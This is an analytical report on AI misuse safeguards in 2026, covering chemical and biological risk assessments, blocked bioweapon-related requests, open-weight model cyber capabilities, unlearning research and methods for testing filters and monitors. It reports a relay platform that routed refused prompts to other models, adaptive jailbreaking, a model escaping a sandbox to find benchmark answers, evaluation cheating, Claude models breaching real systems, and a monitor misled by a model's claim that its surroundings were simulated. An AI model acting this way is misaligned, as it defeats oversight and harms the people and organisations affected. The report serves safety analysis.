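*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 findings, also accepts the verdict but raises concerns about how Anthropic reached it. The finding rests mostly on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the test, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. The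 reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the resources, and ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks.

Laboratory results show that the Mythos models are skilled at molecular design. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%. Mythos 5.2 later developed a method for predicting the structure of protein shells in adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports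 that the method accurately modelled 28 of 34 shells.

Both results come from the kind of work that Fable 5 blocks as molecular design, and they make it harder to argue that the blocked skill is trivial. But neither result tests weapons capability. Adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease, and predicting the structure of a shell is very different from making a virus more harmful.

### The trial of 153 novices

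The best-controlled experiment on biological uplift found no benefit from AI. The research group Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The group randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models on tasks that together modeled the process of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

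Those percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

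The trial provides even less evidence about a skilled team using a current model. Novices fail largely because they lack hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Trained scientists already have that skill, so advice on what to try next, or an analysis that would have taken them two weeks, may be what they need. The trial also measured whether people could complete known procedures, whereas CB-2 concerns designing something new. Models have changed since then, and in August 2026 Anthropic said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

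Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Anthropic's expert exercises are newer and study more relevant people, but they rely on estimates of what the teams could have done alone. A trial that randomly assigned trained biologists to work with Mythos 5.2 or without AI on a harmless but difficult project would fill most of this gap. It would be slow and expensive, and Anthropic would probably release another model before it finished.

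### Who has tried

The people Anthropic has caught seem to resemble the skilled team more than the novice. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five biological cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved chikungunya, bird flu, orthopoxviruses (the family that includes smallpox) and two projects on toxins.

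In the chikungunya case, a user asked Claude in May to help write a grant application for research on making the virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. A classifier blocked the request. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic found that a military research institute would do the work. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that got around regional restrictions and passed any prompt Claude refused to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator returned under new identities.

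The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers had kept the researcher off its more capable models. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, the only reported case that involved Fable or Mythos models was a campaign to copy a model's capabilities.

All this research could have had a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic does not claim to have found anyone building a weapon. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as calling the five cases the most notable and novel examples, so they are not a count of all attempts. Such cases are hard for a filter that reads only the text. The grant application worried Anthropic partly because of who would do the work, which the application concealed.

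### Verified access for life scientists

In September, Anthropic announced the Life Sciences Verification Program for professionals. Members can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) lists drug discovery, biological research, clinical development and manufacturing among the programme's permitted uses. Anthropic developed the programme and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. At the time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the programme had expanded, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply.

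Membership loosens only the biology safeguards, so Mediasat's statement that Mythos 5.2 has no restrictions on cyber or biology is too broad. Passing the biology check does not entitle a drug company to help with exploits, and a security firm with access to Mythos does not automatically get help with virology. This separation limits what a thief can do with any one stolen account.

Anthropic also keeps members' data for its usual 30 days. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible cyber customers who already had a zero-data-retention agreement can keep that agreement for now. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists, whose unpublished drug designs may be very valuable.

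OpenAI has several programmes for biology. Its most capable biological model, GPT-Rosalind, is a separate reasoning model for life sciences research that went to selected business customers in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). For its general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their intended uses. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, after the company reviews their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* adds sponsored access for developers of defensive tools.

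| Programme | Who it is for | What members get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals and organisations doing biomedical research | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's trusted access for biology | Vetted organisations doing legitimate life sciences work | OpenAI's general models for that work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations working to improve health, with strong security and governance | A specialised biology model |
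| Rosalind Biodefense | Trusted developers of biodefence tools | GPT-Rosalind at OpenAI's expense |

OpenAI's cyber programme admits individuals, but its biology programmes are for organisations. This restriction makes sense because a research institution usually has a laboratory that inspectors can visit and staff responsible for biosafety. But it also excludes independent scientists and relies heavily on trust in institutions. The chikungunya proposal had an institutional affiliation. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any check on his employer and qualifications.

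### How biology differs from cyber

Anthropic and OpenAI accept more false positives in biology than in cyber, mainly because the damage is harder to undo. A company can restore hacked systems from backups, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. If one missed request could contribute to an epidemic, blocking thousands of harmless questions may be worth it, especially when a slightly weaker model answers them instead.

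Serious attempts at biological misuse are also rare. Anthropic has a handful of ambiguous cases, so it has to train and test its biology filters mostly on invented ones. By contrast, it banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year, which gave it plenty of real attacks to learn from.

It is also hard to tell whether safeguards are working when attempts are rare. If someone makes a serious attempt once every two years on average, and every attempt succeeds unless the safeguards stop it, 61% of years would pass without an attack with no safeguards, and 78% with safeguards that stop half the attempts. Several years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

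One large advantage for defenders in biology is that an attacker has to do physical work. A hacker can go from a model's answer to a break-in within hours, but making a pathogen takes materials, equipment, trained people and usually months of work that often fails. This gives investigators more time to notice a pattern in an account, as they did with the bird flu researcher, and gives people outside the AI companies a chance to intervene.

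Companies that make DNA to order are the best-known checkpoint. Many compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check who the buyer is. The screening works whichever AI model the buyer used, if any, so it can catch an attacker whom every classifier missed. But it has been voluntary in many places, and a buyer can look for a company that does not screen.

Screening is also weaker against new designs, because the software looks for resemblance to known dangers. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer and ran the results through several companies' screening software. Some of the software missed many of the redesigned proteins. After an update, the software caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to still work.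 DNA screening therefore protects better against the known agents of CB-1 than against the novel ones of CB-2, where a developer's own filters matter more.

### Design tools that anyone can download

The researchers in that study used specialised biological design tools, without needing Claude or GPT. These tools are AI models trained on protein or DNA data to predict structures or propose new molecules. Scientists publish many of them openly so that others can use them to develop drugs, vaccines and enzymes. The *International AI Safety Report* states that only 3% of 375 such tools surveyed had any safeguards. People who run these tools on their own computers have no account that could be banned, and no classifier screens their requests.

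Some developers limit the data they use to train the tools. The team behind Evo 2, a large open model of DNA, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. These controls have to be in place before a model is released, because anyone with suitable data can train a downloaded model further.

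General models make these tools easier to use. Anthropic attributes Claude's success in protein design to "expert-level orchestration" of open-source tools, meaning Claude chose the programs, ran them and judged their results. Someone who has the tools but lacks that expertise would gain a lot from an unrestricted model, so blocking molecular design on Fable 5 still denies them useful help even though the tools are free. A computational biologist who already knows how to use the tools loses much less.

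Cost used to be another barrier. In its earlier protein work, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal model then sped up more than 30 open-source biology models about fourfold on average, and that the company was publishing the code. If computing costs fell in proportion, $10,000 of work would now cost about $2,500. Academic laboratories gain most from this, and the tools were already public. But Anthropic has made unfiltered molecular design tools cheaper for everyone to use, while sending requests for the same work away from Fable 5.

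The gap between Anthropic's restricted and general-release models is closing too. On the company's 24-hour test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, and the general-release Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. On this one skill, Opus 5.5 beat the restricted model from two months earlier, so protection depends on the filters on Opus 5.5 as well as those on Fable.

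## Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open-weight models

Several Chinese companies publish the weights of general-purpose models that compete with Claude and GPT at programming. In early November 2026, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face for anyone to download and run, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Before the release, Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking, because it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

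### Why the weakening has to be in the weights

A downloaded open-weight model doesn't include the classifiers that the developer runs on its own servers. The developer also has no user accounts to vet or ban, and can't patch downloaded copies if someone later discovers a dangerous jailbreak.

Filters can account for much of a model's apparent safety. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, tested its R1 model for a 2025 paper in *Nature* and found it "relatively unsafe" without its external risk control, according to tech360.tv. Refusal training does come with the weights, but users can train it away, as researchers did with Llama 2-Chat for under $200. An attacker might not need to retrain Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on British and American government tests that July, reports that K3's safeguards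 did not stop it from attempting exploits and network attacks.

Monitors that watch an agent's actions also stay on the developer's servers when someone downloads the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 drew attention in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. A hosted service can interrupt a run like that, but only the user can interrupt one on a private machine.

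Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro allows people to modify, retrain and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The licence's few conditions concern large businesses, and a criminal would ignore them anyway. The model's size is a more practical obstacle. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is far too much for a home computer, but an attacker can rent servers or pay a hosting company that does little to vet its customers.

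A developer that wants a downloadable model to be bad at hacking therefore has to keep the skill out of the weights.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training. Most of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found that hacking material had got into two stages of its training. Some was in the text for mid-training, a stage that follows general training and uses more selected material, and the rest was in the reinforcement learning, which included tasks on finding software flaws. Moonshot removed the hacking material from both stages and kept the general programming material.

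The company wrote that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express reports. To measure the effect of the removal, it compared the released model with a similar version trained without it. Both models had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's internal test | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
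|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is an inference. All five scores match a whole number of tasks solved out of 21, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the test has 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the material removed. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

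Even if the drop is real, its importance depends on the attack. In a chain of ten such tasks with no second chances, a model that succeeds 90.5% of the time would finish 37% of the time, and one that succeeds 81% of the time would finish 12% of the time. But attackers usually do get second chances. If attempts were independent, two tries with the released model would succeed 96% of the time, which is better than one try with the stronger version. (Real attempts often fail for the same reason twice, so the gain from retrying would be smaller.)

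The removal did put K3.1 Pro slightly behind DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which people could already use, on this test. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher. Moonshot could therefore argue that K3.1 Pro provided no uplift, because it gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic used the same defence for the Fable 5 jailbreak, and it has the same weakness here, because the level of capability that counts as nothing new rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model.

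Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the scores. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises the company's frankness but notes that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. Outsiders can now test the released model, but to confirm the drop they would also need the version without the removal. They also can't check what Moonshot took out by inspecting the download, because published weights don't necessarily reveal the training data, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes.

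### Whether removal survives further training

Moonshot's figures are for K3.1 Pro as released, but an attacker can train the model further. Much of the material Moonshot removed is easy to replace, because security researchers publish exploits and hacking exercises with worked solutions. A more useful figure would be the model's score after a skilled team had spent a few weeks trying to undo the removal.

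OpenAI ran a test of this kind on its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, before releasing it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cyber, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find. The trained models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below High in both fields. gpt-oss might have slightly increased what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI decided to release it.

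That was a sensible way to decide, but it shows only how much OpenAI's researchers could add with 2025 methods, and the weights are still available to anyone who finds a better one.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, gives little reason to rely on it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024) introduced a method that cut a small model's score on hazardous biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%, with little loss of general knowledge. But *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) showed that training such a model on ten examples unrelated to the removed subject restored most of the hazardous ability. Those examples could not have taught the model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*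 (2024), Deeb and Roger retaught models some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned. This recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other unlearned facts that were not in the retraining data.

Filtering the initial training data works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without text about dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier safeguards added after training had mostly failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool.

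By a rough calculation, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes less than a day on one modern AI chip. An attacker would have more trouble collecting that much relevant text, though a state laboratory might already have it.

In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of language, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". So the encouraging result for small language models may not hold for every kind of model.

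K3.1 Pro is a harder case for data filtering than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot built it on K3 and it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Removing hacking material from the later training stages limits what they add but doesn't erase that earlier knowledge.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

K3.1 Pro's scores suggest that ordinary programming practice teaches a model to hack. The version trained with the cyber material scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the version trained without it scored 47.7 points higher. If those figures are reliable, about five-sixths of the improvement came from training that Moonshot had considered safe to keep. Similarly, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to write exploits came from general progress in coding and reasoning.

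A programmer fixing a program that writes past the end of its memory has to understand what happens to the overwritten data, and an attacker uses the same understanding to take control of the machine. Even if a developer filtered every exploit tutorial out of the training data, the model would still learn this from ordinary debugging. It can also learn the rest by running an exploit, checking whether it worked and trying again within seconds.

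Virology depends much more on facts discovered in the laboratory. Even a very capable model can't work out by reasoning alone which mutation helps a particular virus infect a new host. If a developer removes the papers that report such findings from the training data, the model can't easily rediscover them. But a user can supply the papers, and K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, enough for a large collection.

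The removal that Moonshot describes concerns hacking. On BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that does not test weapons knowledge, K3.1 Pro scored 80.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 81.6%, according to the table in IT之家. Anthropic reroutes most professional biology questions sent to its Fable models, but anyone with enough hardware can ask K3.1 Pro the same questions.

### Other Chinese developers become more cautious

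Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, according to Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and later their biological abilities, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Bloomberg gives no test results for Hy4, so Hy4 is even harder to judge than K3.1 Pro.

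Alibaba presented the newest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without publishing the weights. This protects against misuse much better than removing some training data, since Alibaba can filter requests and close accounts. Customers must also buy access from Alibaba, so safety may not have been its only reason for withholding the weights. Z.AI did publish the weights of GLM-5.3, in August, but first it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, which gave them a small head start of the kind Project Glasswing offered.

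On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that could keep its strongest future models from being downloaded. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the policy has three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately in each area.

| Level | The model's ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
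|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Pass the planned checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open models, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, with release in stages as an option |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show a sufficient margin of safety, or else delay the release, publish another version or limit some abilities |

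Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that permission to offer a model on DeepSeek's website or through its API does not count as permission to publish the weights. DeepSeek also plans to test candidates for download with its service's outer filters switched off. This is the right condition to test because people who download the model would run it without those filters. To estimate the worst case, DeepSeek would also have to try retraining the model for harmful uses, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

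The levels compare a model with its rivals and don't measure how much damage it could do. Suppose a DeepSeek model matched the best closed models in January, making it L3. If American companies released stronger closed models in the spring, it would drop to L2 without becoming any less dangerous, and DeepSeek could then publish it with a committee's approval. Once the best open models had surpassed it, a new model with the same capabilities would count as L1.

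DeepSeek also judges its own models. For L3, the policy calls for an internally documented safety margin, and the company says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and early international discussion, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno. The site also reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. DeepSeek's policy is a clear improvement on that record, but DeepSeek has not yet blocked a release under it.

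The Chinese government may add its own rules. In October its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict the deployment abroad of language models the government considers "world-leading". According to the Indian Express, the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find flaws. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the proposal. Training takes longer than that, so the published draft can hardly have prompted the removal, though Moonshot may have known about the proposal in advance.

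The controls could do a lot to restrict access to dangerous models if China treated posting weights on an international website as an export. Charles Li, an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. A government that saw them that way would want to keep the strongest models from foreigners but would have no reason to weaken them for its own use.

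### How far behind open models are

In a study published in July, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well in cyber as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI also warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

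The British and American assessment of K3 came out on 23 July, just before the model's weights. On the simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had averaged 16 steps in AISI's earlier tests. K3 was therefore about five months behind it, a lag within AISI's range.

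K3 was further behind at building exploits. On ExploitBench's 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 recovered from failed approaches and kept track of long attacks better than earlier open models, but that its research on new flaws did not lead to a confirmed security impact.

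K3.1 Pro may have closed much of that gap by the autumn. Moonshot reported a score of 74.7% on ExploitBench, close to the 78.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general sale four months earlier. The difference was larger on ExploitGym, where K3.1 Pro scored 20.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. The two companies ran their own tests, and the flaws in ExploitBench are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. The companies' scores are not directly comparable with each other or with K3's 32% in the government tests.

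The government testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, but the public gets those models with the filters on. With its filters on, Fable 5 made no progress on cyber benchmarks unless someone tried to evade the filters. K3 was therefore more useful in July to an attacker who couldn't jailbreak Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was far more capable.

Attackers already use these models. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This shows that blocking a closed model sends at least some attackers elsewhere, though not whether the attacks would have failed without AI.

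### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

A head start of a few months is useful to a company that can repair its own software. Someone who later downloads a model as skilled as Mythos Preview can't use the flaws that Mozilla has already fixed against an updated browser. The usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw is also shorter than a lag of four to seven months. If open models stay five months behind, vetted defenders will have each new generation that long before attackers can download an equivalent.

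The delay helps much less where repairs are slow. At their recent pace, open-source maintainers would clear only 9 to 16% of Anthropic's November backlog in four to seven months. Hospitals and factories also run old equipment that nobody will ever update, so an attack that becomes possible in November instead of June would hardly harm them less. The delay helps even less in biology, where building the capacity to detect a new virus and vaccinate against it takes years.

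Gating also leaves defenders without vetted access with weaker tools during those months. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that receive little attention.

The delay a gate provides also depends on the kind of gate. If a developer withholds a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, most attackers have to wait until someone publishes an equally capable model. If it sells the model to the public behind filters, only people who can't defeat the filters have to wait. AISI's experts needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, so the lag of open models hardly matters to a well-funded group.

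On balance, the delay from gating seems worthwhile in cyber if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities, mainly in software whose makers can ship updates quickly. The case is weaker for blocking simple tasks that last year's open models can already do. In biology, a delay of a few months would matter little, so gating helps there only if open developers hold back the same capabilities for much longer.

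Chinese developers could now conceivably withhold their strongest weights, because Alibaba has kept its newest ones and DeepSeek has said when it might do the same. The lag that AISI measures would then grow even if Chinese developers were not falling behind, but it would apply only to the public. When Moonshot published the version of K3.1 Pro that scored 81%, it had already trained one that scored 90.5%, and a state that wanted the stronger version could ask for it.

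## How outsiders can check the safeguards

Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it. The safeguards on Claude and GPT run on the developers' servers, so outsiders see only the models' answers. To find out whether a gated release works, outsiders have to establish five things, each requiring a different kind of access.

| What an outsider has to establish | Access needed | Who has it now |
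|---|---|---|
| What the model can do without safeguards | A version with the classifiers off, and a large computing budget | AISI, CAISI and some contractors, by agreement with the developer |
| How hard the safeguards are to defeat | The complete system with its filters on, and accounts that the developer will not ban | The same testers, private red-teaming firms and, with less access, bug bounty participants |
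| That the tested system is the one customers use | The developer's configuration records, or a customer account to compare with the test copy | The developer has the records, and a tester can open a customer account |
| That this stays true after updates | Customer accounts used repeatedly, and notice of changes | Any customer, within the terms of service, though developers decide what notice to give |
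| That vetting and monitoring catch the wrong users | Applications, account logs and records of bans | The developer, and potentially evaluators who work inside it |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works under voluntary agreements between the British government and several developers, and says those with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with it. AISI can test a model with the developer's cyber filters switched off to measure the model's skill separately from its safeguards. Even then, a score can be too low because the testers limited the model's computing power, or too high because the model took a shortcut. In July 2026 AISI reported such cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

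Testers can also end up with a copy whose safeguards differ from those customers get. AISI could not confirm that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, because the copy it received had a configuration fault. One precaution is to send the same 300 borderline requests to the test copy and to an ordinary customer account. If one blocks 30% of them and the other 45%, they are almost certainly running different safeguards. Equal rates are weaker evidence that the safeguards match, because two different filters can block the same share of requests. The tester should therefore also compare the decisions on each request.

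Outsiders know least about vetting and monitoring. A tester could measure vetting by filing false applications, with the consent of a few senior people at the company who keep the test secret from the staff reviewing applications. If the company rejected all 50 applications from invented security firms, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such applications would succeed. The tester would learn little from this about how well vetting catches dishonest insiders at real firms.

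### Criteria and safety cases

Outsiders need more than test results to judge whether safeguards are good enough. AISI published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025 and an example safety case in May. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

Under criteria of this kind, the developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent, and for which attackers, before testing them. It then explains which safeguards should meet these requirements, gathers evidence that they do, plans how to keep checking after release and argues that all of this is sufficient. Setting the requirements first matters because a developer that sets them after seeing the results can call almost any result a success. Thezvi made this complaint about Anthropic's CB-2 tests.

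A safety case for a public model's cyber filters might claim that a criminal group will not get a new working exploit from the model. The argument could run as follows:

- The model gives exploits only to someone who has a jailbreak.
- Developing a jailbreak takes an expert at least a certain number of hours.
- The developer usually closes the account before the expert succeeds.
- If someone does succeed, the developer finds and blocks the jailbreak before many people use it.

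AISI could often jailbreak GPT-5.6 within hours, so the case for releasing that model depends heavily on closing accounts and blocking jailbreaks quickly.

The weakest numbers in a safety case are usually the estimates of how people will behave. Suppose 1,000 people a year would misuse a model if it were easy. If the effort of finding a jailbreak deters 95% of them, 50 remain, and if it deters 80%, 200 remain. Nobody has good data for choosing between those figures. A safety case can still be useful if it states the assumption openly, because outsiders can then dispute it.

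### What 3,000 blocked requests would prove

If testers send 3,000 harmful requests and the safeguards block every one, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%, provided the trials are independent. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which estimates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of trials when there are no failures.

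At a failure rate of 0.1%, safeguards would still let through 1,000 of every million harmful requests. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one answer after about 700 tries.

The trials in a jailbreak test are rarely independent, though. The 3,000 requests might consist of 30 jailbreaks, each tried on 100 questions. If a jailbreak tends to work on nearly all the questions or on none, the testers have effectively run 30 trials. If all 30 fail, they can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of similar jailbreaks work. The calculation also covers only jailbreaks like those in the sample, so AISI could get past Fable 5's filters with a new jailbreak even though 30 public ones had failed.

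The calculation is least useful against an attacker who adapts. If one phrasing in a million gets past a filter, a test of 3,000 random phrasings would miss it 99.7% of the time. But an attacker can change a blocked prompt slightly, keep whichever version came closest to working and try again, rather than choosing phrasings at random. Once they find one that works, they can use it every time, so their failure rate falls from almost 100% to almost zero even though the filter hasn't changed.

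For such attackers, the effort needed to find a jailbreak is a better measure than the share of requests blocked. A version of the rule of three applies here too. If testers have the same chance of success in every hour and fail for a given time, they can be 95% confident that the average time to succeed is more than about a third of that time. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete exploit from that model alone, which puts the average above about 25 hours for testers with the same skill and methods. To show that the average exceeds 1,000 hours, experts would have to fail for 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. Proving that a safeguard is strong therefore takes a lot of expert time, and developers release new models every few months.

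### Probing the live service

Pre-launch test results also go out of date. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier in June and its biology classifier in August, and either change could have opened a gap that the launch tests could not have found.

A tester can look for such gaps by sending a fresh batch of harmful requests to the live service every week. Suppose an update accidentally raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. With 300 requests a week and an alarm at two or more failures, the tester would notice in the first week about 80% of the time. If nothing had changed, the tester would get a false alarm in about 4% of weeks. The requests have to be new each time because a developer that knew them could train its filter to block those and little else.

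A tester who sends mostly forbidden requests looks like an attacker, so the developer may ban the account. The tester would want to know how long the developer takes to do so, but needs a promise before testing that the developer will reopen the account or accept a new one.

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it invited security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of the live system through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. These reports help Anthropic fix particular jailbreaks, but they can't be used to calculate how often the safeguards fail, because few people report unsuccessful attempts and someone who finds a very good jailbreak may prefer to sell it.

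### Searching the logs

Inspectors can search logs for harmful sessions that the monitors missed, but these are so rare that a random sample usually contains none. If one unflagged session in a million is malicious, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions has a 99% chance of containing no malicious ones. Inspectors learn more by planting test attacks. If testers secretly run 200 attack sessions through customer accounts and the monitors flag 190, the monitors probably catch between 91% and 98% of attacks of that kind.

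Even a large search by a developer for its own incidents can miss one, as Anthropic found in 2026. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The partner that built the evaluations had told the models they had no internet access, but had mistakenly left the evaluations connected. Anthropic had found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

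Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have found all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

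The earliest of the incidents disclosed in July happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar. The letter also says that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The January incident went unnoticed for even longer.

AI reviewers can also accept false claims in the text they read. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on the July incidents. They would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. An inspector should therefore also have records that the model did not write, such as network traffic logs.

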